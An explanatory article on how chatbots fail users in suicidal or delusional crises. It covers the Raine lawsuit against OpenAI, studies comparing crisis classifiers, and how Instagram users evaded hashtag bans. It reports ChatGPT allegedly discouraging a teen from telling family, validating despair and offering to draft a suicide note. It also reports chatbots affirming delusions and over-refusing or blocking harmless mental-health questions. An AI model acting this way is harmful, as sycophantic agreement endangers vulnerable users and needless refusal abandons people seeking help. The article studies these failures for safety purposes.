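# External guardrails and model retraining as fixes for chatbot failures in users' crises

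## Crisis failures and the places where a fix can act

Large language models power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Most people use these chatbots for help with homework, code or letters, but a small share write to them while suicidal, harming themselves, manic or losing touch with reality. Sometimes a reply or series of replies increases the danger to such a person, which is called a crisis failure. Developers have two broad remedies: putting safeguards around the model, such as filters, time limits and hotline banners, or retraining the model so that it tends to reply differently. OpenAI, among others, does both. Critics object that external safeguards don't remove the cause of the harm, while developers defend using several layers because one may catch what another misses.

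### The Raine case

Adam Raine, a California high school student, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025, aged 16, and that August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that the chatbot had become his closest confidant and that from January 2025 it gave him technical information about suicide methods. When he wrote that he felt close only to ChatGPT and his brother, it allegedly replied that his brother had met only the version of him that he chose to show. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to. Five days before his death, he worried that his parents would blame themselves. ChatGPT allegedly replied that he did not owe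 them his survival and offered to draft a suicide note.

OpenAI also ran a moderation system, which scores each message or image on how likely it is to contain self-harm, violence or other listed content. Edelson PC alleges that this system flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory feature had stored his age, and by March he was spending nearly four hours a day on the service. The lawyers say that OpenAI's image recognition detected self-harm injuries in photographs he uploaded that spring. His last photograph, which showed his preparations, allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk.

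According to the family, none of this ever stopped a conversation. The lawyers point out that ChatGPT did refuse requests for copyrighted text and for some images of public figures, so OpenAI had the means to end a conversation. They also allege that the company had loosened its rules for conversations about suicide before Raine died. Logging a score does not ensure that a person or program acts on it. According to the complaint, analyzing whole conversations "would have revealed" the warning signs, which suggests that OpenAI did not do so. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, offers a mundane explanation. OpenAI's investigations team was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

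In a court filing on 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Raine's death and said the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, as Carrier Management (2025) reported. According to the filing, Raine told ChatGPT that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that people he had reached out to for help had ignored him. OpenAI also argued that he had misused ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause* lists the rules the company invoked, which require minors to have a parent's permission and prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental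 health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selectively from the chats, and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. By February 2026 the court had coordinated the suit with a number of similar cases in one California proceeding, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

The two sides' counts do not contradict each other, because one chat history can contain both more than 100 referrals to help and the replies that the family's lawyers quote. If it does, the hotline messages appeared repeatedly while the rest of the conversation went on as before. That would fit both OpenAI's account, in which the young man's risk long predated the product, and the family's, in which the conversation was doing harm despite the repeated referrals.

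### Five ways to fail

The most obvious failure is supplying dangerous information. A single reply can be harmful on its own, so a filter that checks one reply at a time has some chance of catching it. But the filter may miss the danger when something the user wrote an hour earlier changes the meaning of an innocent-looking question.

Discouraging someone from telling others is harder to spot because the words may be harmless. The alleged remark about Raine's brother reads as warm out of context, but it is dangerous because it pushes the brother away. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, lists connection to family and friends among the factors that make a suicide attempt less likely, even in people who have suicidal thoughts.

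Validating despair means agreeing with a person's hopelessness. When Raine wrote that life is meaningless, ChatGPT allegedly answered that the mindset "makes sense in its own dark way". Saltz and Leibowicz note that a skilled clinician also validates pain but then gently challenges the thinking that goes with it. A chatbot that only validates is showing sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or their interests.

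A chatbot can affirm delusions without any mention of suicide. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report about a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid beliefs. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a later lawsuit, which alleges that the chatbot drove a man with bipolar disorder deeper into his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives a milder example, in which a user who has not slept for two nights says he is invincible and can drive around the clock, and the model takes this for play and explores the idea with him. A detector tuned to talk of self-harm would miss this exchange. OpenAI conceded in the same post that its first safeguards had concentrated on acute self-harm.

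The opposite failure is withdrawal, in which a user discloses that she is at risk and the chatbot refuses to engage, shows a phone number and ends the exchange. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting off people in crisis may itself be harmful because it abandons them just as they speak up. Some people also avoid hotlines because they fear involuntary hospitalization, so a phone number alone may not get them help. Withdrawal complicates every remedy because the simplest rule against dangerous information is to refuse the whole subject, which causes the chatbot to withdraw.

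The definition of a crisis failure does not quite cover another kind of case. Axios describes a 29-year-old woman who asked ChatGPT to help write her suicide note. ChatGPT did not encourage her to die, but it also alerted nobody, whereas the law would have required a human therapist to report the danger. Better wording in the reply would not have fixed this, because alerting someone depends on what the rest of the product does after a user discloses a risk.

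### How common such conversations are

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These groups overlap, so adding the percentages would overstate the total.

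Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, the first share comes to about 1.2 million people and the second to slightly under 600,000. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but gave no new percentages. If the old percentages still held, the counts would be roughly 1.35 million and 630,000.

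These figures estimate how many people bring a crisis to the chatbot, not how many get a harmful reply, which can't be worked out from them. If one in a hundred of the 1.2 million did, a rate chosen only to show the scale, that would be 12,000 people in a week. The estimates also depend on OpenAI's own definitions and detection tools. OpenAI warned that the numbers might change materially as its methods improve, because with events this rare a small change in measurement has a large effect on the result. Signs of crisis are even rarer among messages than among users. About one message in 2,000 contains explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking, and about one in 10,000 contains possible signs of psychosis or mania. Any safeguard that begins by detecting a crisis has to find those messages among all the rest.

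### What retraining changes

A language model is a file of numbers, usually billions of them, called weights. A computer combines the weights with a stretch of text through a long series of multiplications and additions to calculate a probability for each fragment of text that might come next. It picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats. The model's response to a user who mentions suicide therefore depends on the weights and the text it is given, as the file contains no written rule for that situation.

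Developers set a model's weights in stages. In the first, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after each error. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves toward users. People or other models write good replies and grade bad ones, and the developer adjusts the weights to make better replies more likely. For its 2025 update, OpenAI drew on more than 170 clinicians. Some wrote ideal responses to mental health messages, and others rated responses from different models.

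Training gives a model a disposition, which is what it tends to do across many situations when no outside system steps in. A disposition is only a tendency because the same message can draw different replies on different tries, and everything earlier in the conversation affects which reply is likely. This is one reason safety training can weaken in long chats, a problem OpenAI has conceded its models have. An external guardrail is any safeguard that acts around a model and leaves its weights unchanged.

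### One message on its way through the product

Suppose a student tells a chatbot late at night that nobody would notice if she were gone. Companies build their chatbots differently and publish only some of the details, so the description that follows is a composite.

Before the student types her message, the company has already decided some of what will happen to it. OpenAI estimates its users' ages, and since August 2026 it has placed anyone who seems to be under 18 in a separate version with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The product then begins the conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer that the student normally does not see. A developer can add a line about hotlines or tone to this prompt in an afternoon. The model processes those instructions, the earlier messages, any stored memories and the new message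 as one continuous text.

Next, the input check uses a classifier, here a model whose only job is to label messages, to score what the student wrote for signs of crisis. Companies respond to a high score differently. In Saltz and Leibowicz's survey of company practice, Anthropic's classifier triggers a crisis banner, while Google's Gemini shows crisis resources and does not continue the conversation. But the student's sentence contains no alarming word and may well score low.

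A router may then choose which of several models answers. By October 2025 OpenAI was sending sensitive conversations that began on other models to ones it considered safer. The chosen model then writes a reply, and retraining acts at this step. If post-training has worked, the model treats the student's sentence as a possible sign of risk and asks about it, whether or not the classifier flagged it.

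An output check can screen the reply before the user sees it. OpenAI says it automatically blocks replies that its classifiers flag as violating the model's safety training, with stricter settings for minors and logged-out users. It also admits that some content got through because the classifier rated it as less serious than it was. The interface then displays the reply, perhaps with a hotline banner, a reminder to take a break or a button for emergency services. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can also set hours when the service is off.

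Human review comes last, if at all. In August 2025 OpenAI had a small team reviewing conversations in which users seemed to be planning to harm others, and it could report them to the police. It did not refer self-harm cases, citing privacy. The subheading of Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" of reviewers who cannot keep up. OpenAI has since added alerts to parents, but in Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen parent-linked accounts without triggering an alert.

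The Raine allegations cover most of this route. A classifier scored the messages, the model wrote the replies, no output check blocked them and no person stepped in. A banner, a change of model and an alert to a parent may all depend on the same classifier score, and if that score is 0%, as the family's lawyers say it was for the last photograph, none of them happens. Only the model's own disposition doesn't need a separate detector to trigger it. The model must still detect the danger itself, and in Raine's case it allegedly did so and carried on.

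### Where the division blurs

Developers make roughly the same distinction between the two kinds of fix. OpenAI refers to "model protections and product interventions" for teenagers, and Saltz and Leibowicz separate a model layer from a product layer and a policy layer, which consists of the rules and processes for moderation. Still, several common measures do not fit neatly into either category.

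A system prompt is an external guardrail because it changes a model's behavior, sometimes a great deal, without changing its weights, and the old behavior returns if the prompt is removed. It still depends on the model's disposition to follow instructions. A router is also external because it changes no weights, but it helps only if the model it switches to is disposed to handle a crisis better than the first.

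Hotline messages can come from an external guardrail or from the model itself, and the user sees a telephone number in both cases. Anthropic's banner comes from a classifier outside the model. OpenAI says of ChatGPT's referrals to crisis lines that the logic "is built into model behavior", meaning that the model learned in training to write them. If that was true of the version Raine used, then the same trained model that allegedly wrote the harmful replies also wrote many of the 100 or more referrals that OpenAI cites in its defense.

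OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a measure that combines an external fix with retraining. A separate model writes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can consult in a later conversation. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use these notes more carefully, which changes its weights. In the company's tests across multiple conversations, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% on the model that was then ChatGPT's default. That figure covers the notes and the training together, so it can't be used to separate their effects.

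A workable test for the doubtful cases is to ask whether the model would still answer the student differently if everything around it were removed. This matters in practice because other companies build products on these models and may not keep the surrounding systems. Meta, for instance, offers developers a separate safety classifier, Llama Guard, to use with its Llama models, and Saltz and Leibowicz note that developers can enable such protections "(or not)". Developers who use a model also get the effects of its post-training, because those are in the weights, but a filter protects only the users of products whose developers have switched it on.

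## Classifier filters that detect and block

A filter is a classifier plus a rule for acting on its score. If the score is above a set threshold, the product takes an action such as blocking a reply or showing a hotline. The developer chooses the threshold and the action, and those choices can make the same classifier useful or nearly useless.

### Which text the classifier gets

An input filter, which checks the user's message, can identify a person in danger early enough to change how the product handles the rest of the conversation, but it can't catch a bad reply to a harmless message. An output filter, which checks the reply, can block dangerous information no matter how the user asked for it. But if it checks the reply without the rest of the conversation, it is unlikely to catch a remark like the alleged one about Adam Raine's brother.

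Input filters also need context. "I can't do this anymore" could express frustration with a task or suicidal thoughts, and a classifier can't reliably tell which from that sentence alone. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) describes an input filter from the health company Sword Health that uses the earlier conversation to label each new message as safe, self-harm or harm to others. "Safe" includes depression without suicidal thoughts, past traumas and figures of speech such as "drowning in work", which filters tuned to sensitive topics often flag.

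MindGuard is a small language model trained on 5,812 labeled examples. To produce them, its developers had a larger model, GLM-4.6, play patients talking with a chatbot therapist in about 300 scenarios and then label the patients' messages. MindGuard's score for a new message is the probability it gives the word "unsafe" at the place in its answer where the label belongs.

### Where to set the threshold

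The Raine complaint shows how much can depend on the cutoff. By its count, a 90% cutoff would have interrupted the conversation 23 times and a 50% cutoff 181 times, but neither would have interrupted it at the last photograph.

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was tuning its blocking thresholds because its classifier had underestimated the severity of some harmful content. A lower threshold can catch content that scored just under the old cutoff. Catching harmful content that scores near zero requires a better classifier, because a threshold that low would also block almost everything else.

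Sensitivity is the share of real crises that a filter flags, and specificity is the share of ordinary cases that it leaves alone. Lowering the threshold for flagging a message raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. Farinhas and colleagues measured this trade-off on 1,134 messages that psychologists wrote while playing patients in 67 chatbot conversations. Three other psychologists labeled the messages and found 3.7% of them dangerous, or about 42. With the threshold set to catch 90% of the dangerous messages, the larger version of the MindGuard filter also flagged 3.1% of the safe ones. Catching 95% raised the share of safe messages flagged to 5.4%. In this test set, the change catches about two more dangerous messages and adds about 25 false alarms.

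Meta's Llama Guard 3 did somewhat worse on the same messages, with a false-flag rate of 8.8% compared with 6.6%. The set had only 42 dangerous messages, so missing one lowers sensitivity by more than two percentage points, and small differences between filters mean little.

### What happens after a flag

The bluntest response to a high classifier score is to block the user's message from reaching the model or to withhold the model's reply. The product then usually shows a fixed text in place of the reply. A hotline banner interferes less because the conversation continues underneath it.

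Other products use the flag to alert a person. In *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023) built a crisis detector with data from Cerebral, a telehealth company that receives thousands of patient messages a day. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, they began by labeling a random sample of 200,000 messages as crisis or non-crisis. The detector helps crisis specialists reach urgent cases sooner. Because a specialist reads the message first, a false alarm takes some staff time, and the patient may never notice it.

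A flag can also change what the chatbot writes. Farinhas and colleagues tested a filter that instructed the chatbot to respond to a crisis whenever it flagged a message. Simulated patients held 725 conversations that began with everyday stress and later turned dangerous. A chatbot running on GLM-4.6 carried on as usual in 25.1% of the conversations without a filter and in 7.6% with the smaller MindGuard filter. The share of conversations in which the chatbot engaged with the danger in a potentially harmful way fell from 13.7% to 3.3%.

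These are large improvements, but GLM-4.6 wrote and labeled the filter's training data and also scored the results. If GLM-4.6 misses some kind of danger, the filter probably learned to miss it too, and the scores would not show it. The reductions were similar with two other chatbot models, but GLM-4.6 scored those as well.

From outside a product, it can be hard to tell whether a filter failed to detect a crisis or failed to act on it. *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports on an evaluation by researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, showed its crisis alerts inconsistently when users described specific plans to harm themselves. The classifier may have scored those messages too low, or the rule that should have triggered the alert may not have run.

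### Verily's comparison of three filters

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) compared a filter from the health technology company Verily with general-purpose filters from OpenAI and the chipmaker NVIDIA. Verily's filter, a large language model with detailed instructions, detects whether a message shows a crisis and then classifies the type.

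The researchers used language models to write 1,800 messages. Half were crisis messages, covering abuse, neglect, eating disorders, psychosis, self-harm, suicide, substance misuse, violence toward others and combinations of these. The other half were ordinary health messages. Two licensed clinicians labeled all of them. The table shows each filter's sensitivity for any crisis and for three of the crisis types, along with its overall specificity.

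| Filter | Any crisis | Suicide | Self-harm | Psychosis | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily | 0.990 | 0.944 | 0.939 | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.419 | 0.675 | 0.702 | 0.208 | 0.999 |
| NVIDIA NeMo | 0.759 | 0.762 | 0.840 | 0.685 | 0.756 |

Verily's filter missed 9 of the 900 crisis messages, NVIDIA's missed 217 and OpenAI's missed 523. On the ordinary messages, Verily's filter raised 7 false alarms, NVIDIA's raised 220 and OpenAI's raised 1.

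The overall figure of 0.419 is an unfair measure of OpenAI's moderation model, because the model was never meant to detect neglect or psychosis and only partly covers abuse, eating disorders and substance misuse. It caught less than a tenth of the neglect messages. The model is meant to detect suicide and self-harm, yet it missed roughly three in ten of those messages, even though nine in ten crisis messages in the test stated the danger outright. Nelson and colleagues tested the moderation model alone, so their result doesn't show how often ChatGPT as a whole misses such messages.

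Verily's own result also needs discounting. The company paid for the study, and eight of the nine authors work there and own equity in it. The ordinary messages were easy to tell apart from crises because they were about topics like appointments, insurance, lab results and diet. The list of topics has no category for a widow describing her grief or a novelist working on a death scene, which would test whether a filter can tell a painful subject from a dangerous situation.

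The two clinicians' agreement was 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which also suggests that the messages were easy to classify. In *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026), four experts sorted 206 messages from public mental health datasets, and their average agreement on the same scale was about 0.55. When one expert saw an anxiety crisis, another saw no crisis about half the time. No filter can be 99% right about messages on which experts disagree.

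Nelson and colleagues also ran the filters on 794 messages from an NVIDIA dataset about suicide and self-harm. Verily's filter still caught 98.2% of the crises, but its specificity dropped to 0.859, so it flagged about one in seven non-crisis messages. The sensitivity of OpenAI's filter rose to 0.882 on this narrower subject. The three filters' specificities no longer differed significantly. NVIDIA had trained its own filter on some of these messages, which may have helped it.

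Both tests used single messages with no surrounding conversation. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations in *Beyond Simulations*. They object that safety tests for mental health chatbots mostly use small simulated sets, and that it is unknown how these relate to real language. People in distress may also hide their meaning in coded words, but only 8.6% of Verily's crisis messages contained them.

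### Why most alarms are false when crises are rare

Half of Verily's messages were crises. In a real product the share, called the base rate, is far lower, and this changes what an alarm means. The useful measure is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are real crises:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

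A filter with Verily's best figures has a sensitivity of 0.990 and a specificity of 0.992. If it screened a million messages and 2% of them were crises, it would catch 19,800 of the 20,000 crisis messages. It would also wrongly flag 7,840 (0.8%) of the 980,000 ordinary messages, so about 72% of its flags would be correct.

OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thinking. At that rate, a million messages include 500 crises, and the filter catches 495 of them. It also wrongly flags 0.8% of the 999,500 ordinary messages, which is 7,996. Only about 6% of the flags are right, although the filter is as accurate as before. OpenAI makes the same point with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

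The 6% figure is uncertain. Nelson and colleagues' margin of error for specificity runs from 0.984 to 0.996, which puts the positive predictive value between 3% and 11%. Verily's filter also looks for more kinds of crisis than are included in the 0.05% base rate. If the base rate for all of them were twice as high, about 11% of flags would be right. But with the lower specificity from the NVIDIA messages, only about one flag in 290 would be right.

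A filter that flags less readily has a higher share of correct flags but misses more crises. At the error rates of OpenAI's moderation model in the same test, about 17% of the flags would be correct, and the filter would miss 290 of the 500 crises.

The harm from false flags depends on what a flag triggers. If only 6% of flagged messages are real crises, a filter that blocks them all would stop about 16 ordinary messages for every one from a person in crisis. Some of the 16 would come from people who are grieving, worried about a friend or studying for a nursing exam. Blocking harmless requests is called over-refusal, and Farinhas and colleagues warn that shutting down a conversation about mental health can increase shame and teach people not to disclose. Showing the same 16 people a hotline banner would be a minor nuisance. A developer can set a low threshold for the banner and a much higher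 one for blocking, and reserve the most drastic steps for cases that a person has read.

False alarms also accumulate. At a specificity of 0.992, someone who sends 100 ordinary messages has about a 55% chance of triggering the filter at least once, assuming that the errors are independent. Repetition can help detect real crises too, because a person in crisis often sends more than one message that could trigger the filter.

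Nelson and colleagues conclude that even the best filters raise too many false alarms to be used alone, and recommend that people check the flagged messages. For the filter in this example, people would have to read about 8,500 messages in every million. A second automatic check could reduce that number. If it were as accurate as the first and their mistakes were unrelated, about 88% of the messages that both flagged would be real crises. That share would be much lower if both classifiers made mistakes on the same kinds of sentence.

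### A model can recognize a crisis and still answer badly

Chatbot models can classify messages themselves, which raises the question of why they need a separate filter. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues gave about 2,000 messages to five models from 2024 and 2025, three times each, without adding a system prompt or earlier conversation. One of the five, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, scored every reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). The researchers had first checked its scores against those of two human raters.

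Most replies scored well. The share with the worst score ranged from 0.26% for OpenAI's gpt-5-nano to 2.79% for xAI's grok-4-fast. Grok-4-fast's replies to messages about self-harm got the worst score 17.5% of the time, often because they opened with a brief caution but then gave the dangerous information.

All five models had trouble with indirect questions, in which a person asks for facts without mentioning any intention. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues found that models tended to answer such questions neutrally even though they could label them as signs of a crisis. In one example, gpt-4o-mini, which was both the labeler and one of the chatbots tested, labeled a question about self-injury as self-harm. As a chatbot, it answered the same question as if it were a general medical query.

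If a model recognizes the danger when that is its only task, a developer can run that task separately and make the product act on the answer, which is a good argument for a filter. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues recommend running such filters alongside the model or ahead of it, but they did not test any. They also did not measure existing filters separately from the models, so their results show how often a bad reply came out but not which safeguard should have stopped it.

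### Rules written by clinicians

Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, built a module of this kind and tested it partly on conversations from that study. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology decided what a chatbot's reply must and must not do:

- In a crisis or a conversation about self-harm, the reply must include 988 or 911, the US crisis line and emergency number.
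- If the user's distress or impairment is moderate or worse, the reply must suggest a medical or mental health professional.
- The reply must not give a dose or instructions for taking a medication it names.
- In conversations about self-harm or disordered eating, the reply must not affirm the behavior or give a numeric target.

The layer first breaks the exchange into sixteen facts, such as whether the user seems to be in crisis and whether the reply mentions a professional. Llama 3.3, a language model, determines fifteen of them, and ordinary software determines the last by searching the reply for 988 or 911. A fixed program then applies the rules to these facts and either lets the reply through, adds a line suggesting professional help, or blocks the reply and shows a substitute message. A theorem prover confirmed that the rules behave consistently, but this can't guarantee that the facts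 are right.

The researchers compared the layer with a language-model judge, which received the same rules and decided in one step whether a reply broke them. Both used Llama 3.3. They reached the same outcome on only 104 of 294 exchanges, or 35%. The largest group of disagreements came from the judge wrongly marking replies as lacking a crisis resource. It did this for 55 of 65 replies that already contained 988 or 911. When the researchers asked the same model only whether a resource was present, it detected one in 54 of those 55.

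The judge did better in other respects. The researchers could score one rule, on crisis resources, against the clinicians' labels. Among 81 exchanges that did not break this rule, the layer raised a false alarm on 39 and the judge on 23. Each missed 2 of the 13 real violations, but 13 is too few to show whether one detects violations better than the other. Of the replies to 50 messages chosen as harmless, the layer blocked 22 and the judge 4. The layer also took 14 seconds per exchange, compared with 4 for the judge.

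Explicit rules let engineers trace a bad decision to its cause, which Lyu and colleagues soon needed to do. During the project they narrowed the definition of acute distress so that, for example, "I can't take it anymore" about a breakup would no longer count as a crisis. Measured against the clinicians' labels, the specificity of the layer's crisis signal rose from 27.6% to 60.5%, while its sensitivity fell from 94.4% to 83.3%. But the revised layer blocked 16.0% of 500 boundary prompts, up from 6.0% before the change. These prompts were health questions that sound risky but that most of a panel of safety classifiers had judged harmless.

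Most of the 50 additional blocks came from a side effect of the new wording, and only 6 came from the changes to the rules themselves. With the new wording, Llama could no longer determine in 56 cases whether the user was in acute distress. The layer assumes the more dangerous possibility when a fact is undetermined, so it blocked all 56 replies.

The treatment of uncertainty also explains most of the layer's other interventions. The layer added a referral line to 364 of the 500 replies, nearly always because it could not grade the user's distress or impairment, and left only 56 unchanged. If it had treated facts it could not determine as harmless, it would have blocked 24 replies. Sending every undecided case to a person would have meant reviewing 431 replies. The two clinicians saw these drawbacks and kept the cautious setting.

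Boundary prompts are deliberately difficult, so the 16% is not an estimate of how often the layer would block ordinary conversations. Classifiers rather than clinicians judged the prompts harmless, so a few of the blocks may have been justified. Even so, Lyu and colleagues say the layer is not ready for users. A developer could easily make the same mistake with a less transparent filter and have no way to find the cause.

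### Harm that no single message contains

Filters that judge one message or reply at a time are much worse suited to detecting a chatbot's slow affirmation of a delusion than to detecting dangerous information.

An output filter that checks each reply separately can miss harm that builds up over weeks. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has noticed a pattern in prime numbers, and the chatbot calls the idea interesting. A week later he thinks the pattern could break bank encryption, and the chatbot helps him work out the consequences. By the end of the month he believes people are following him because of his discovery, and the chatbot advises him to be careful whom he tells. Checked separately, these replies look like encouragement for a hobby, help with a thought experiment and sensible advice about discretion, so each can score well below the filter's threshold even as the man becomes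 steadily more ill.

Some filters aren't designed to detect delusions. MindGuard's only labels for danger are self-harm and harm to others, so it would classify a delusion without a threat in it as safe. Verily's filter does have a category for psychosis, and in the company's test, which used single messages written to show psychosis, it caught 96% of them. A filter that accurate might catch the man's fear of being followed, but by then the chatbot would have been agreeing with him for weeks.

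Rarity is an even bigger problem for detecting psychosis than for detecting suicide risk. If one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, as OpenAI estimates, and a filter matches Verily's figures for the psychosis category, about 2% of its flags would be correct.

Giving the classifier more of the conversation should help, up to a point. Farinhas and colleagues trained MindGuard on simulated conversations of 6 to 36 turns and limited the text to 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words. Someone who chats for hours a day, as Raine allegedly did, would soon exceed that limit. MindGuard also doesn't track risk across sessions, and its developers acknowledge that it may miss patterns that build up gradually. OpenAI's safety summaries carry warnings between chats, but as of May 2026 OpenAI was using them only for the risk of suicide, self-harm and harm to others.

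A classifier with the whole history would still have to judge whether a belief is false. A woman who writes that her employer is reading her messages may be ill or may be right. A religious experience or a long role-playing game can also resemble a delusion in writing. To train such a classifier, developers would need many long conversations in which experts had marked where support became harmful, and experts already disagree about much shorter texts.

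Blocking also comes too late to undo harm that has built up over a long conversation. If a filter withholds the chatbot's 300th reply, the user has already read the other 299. The model also bases its next reply on as many of those earlier replies as fit in its context window.

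## How users evaded self-harm and pro-eating-disorder filters on social media

Social media companies began filtering hashtags about self-harm and eating disorders roughly a decade before ChatGPT appeared. Researchers have since studied how users responded, and their findings give some idea of how well chatbot filters may work over time.

### Hashtag bans and new spellings

In February 2012 a Huffington Post writer exposed blogs on Tumblr that promoted eating disorders, and other publications soon criticized Instagram and Pinterest too. *Beyond the hashtag* (Gerrard, 2018) reports that by May all three platforms had announced measures against pro-eating-disorder content, which presents an eating disorder as a way of life instead of an illness. They began showing a public service message to anyone who searched for certain hashtags, and Instagram also blocked the search results for some.

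A hashtag ban is much simpler than a classifier. Software checks each tag against a list of banned words, so a tag that differs by one letter gets through. Platforms liked the method because users had already labeled their own posts, so nobody had to interpret the photographs.

Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016), in *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*, studied how users responded to Instagram's ban on certain tags. The researchers could not search for the banned tags, so they started from nine related tags that still worked and used 30 days of posts to find the community's other popular tags. After removing ambiguous tags and posts about recovery, they had 6.5 million posts from January 2011 to November 2014. They identified 17 tags that Instagram had restricted, wrote search patterns for altered spellings of each and checked the matches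 by hand.

Users created 672 spelling variants of the 17 restricted tags, about 40 per tag, according to a follow-up study of the same data, *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation* by Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017). About 2.4 million posts carried a restricted tag or a variant. Just over half of these carried only variants, so a filter that blocked only the 17 original tags would have missed them.

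Chancellor and colleagues found that posts with variant spellings drew more engagement from other users. Georgia Tech's news release, *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016), reports that these posts also mentioned self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders. The comparison can't establish the claim in the release's full title that banning words makes matters worse, because the people most committed to the community may have been the most likely to learn a new spelling. In that case, the ban separated them from the others without making anyone more ill.

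The spellings also moved further from the originals. Stewart and colleagues counted how many letters someone would have to add, remove or replace to turn a restricted tag into its variant ("gray" and "grey" are one edit apart). Variants one edit away appeared in 41.1% of the posts and variants four edits away in 10.4%. A filter that tolerates small misspellings could catch variants one edit away, but catching those four edits away would also block many harmless words, because four edits are enough to turn one short word into a different one.

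Newcomers used the most heavily altered spellings, and people moved back toward standard spelling the longer they stayed. Anyone maintaining a list of banned words therefore faced a steady supply of new people and new spellings. Some of the newcomers may have been old members who had opened new accounts after Instagram removed them, but Stewart and colleagues could not check this. Posts with more heavily altered tags got slightly more likes but not more comments.

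Twitter did not restrict these tags, so Stewart and colleagues used 4,043 tweets for comparison. A variant appeared in 15.0% of the tweets, compared with 51.9% of the Instagram posts. After April 2012, when Instagram's ban probably began, the share of posts with a variant rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram and did not change significantly on Twitter. The two platforms had somewhat different users, but the difference is good evidence that the ban caused much of the change in spelling.

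### Posts without hashtags

Some users did not need a new spelling because they used no hashtags. Gerrard opened new accounts on Instagram and Tumblr and looked for the same communities without searching for hashtags. Instagram restricted hashtag searches but not searches for people, which returned 96 accounts whose names or profiles referred openly to eating disorders. On Tumblr, Gerrard followed topics and let the platform suggest blogs. Of the 2,612 posts collected in these ways, only 779 (30%) had a hashtag.

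Members recognized one another through details that would mean little to outsiders, such as numbers in a profile, a style of photography or a statement denying any connection with the community. Gerrard took a long time to learn these signals, but a moderator may have a few seconds for each post. Outsiders can also misread the signals, since fitness accounts post some of the same numbers.

The 30% does not show how many people gave up hashtags to avoid moderation, because Gerrard had no figures from before 2012 and many ordinary posts have no hashtags either. But whatever the users' reasons, most of these posts had no hashtags for a filter to check.

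The platforms' recommendation systems also undermined their search filters. Tumblr displayed a warning when someone searched for an eating disorder. When Gerrard followed one as a topic, the app displayed "Lovely" and a message that the best posts about it would appear automatically. Pinterest emailed suggestions almost every day, and alongside images related to eating disorders it suggested searches about death and suicide. Gerrard had not posted or liked anything. Search filters may have protected curious people who had not yet found such a community, but those already in one rarely needed to search.

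### Molly Russell and recommended content

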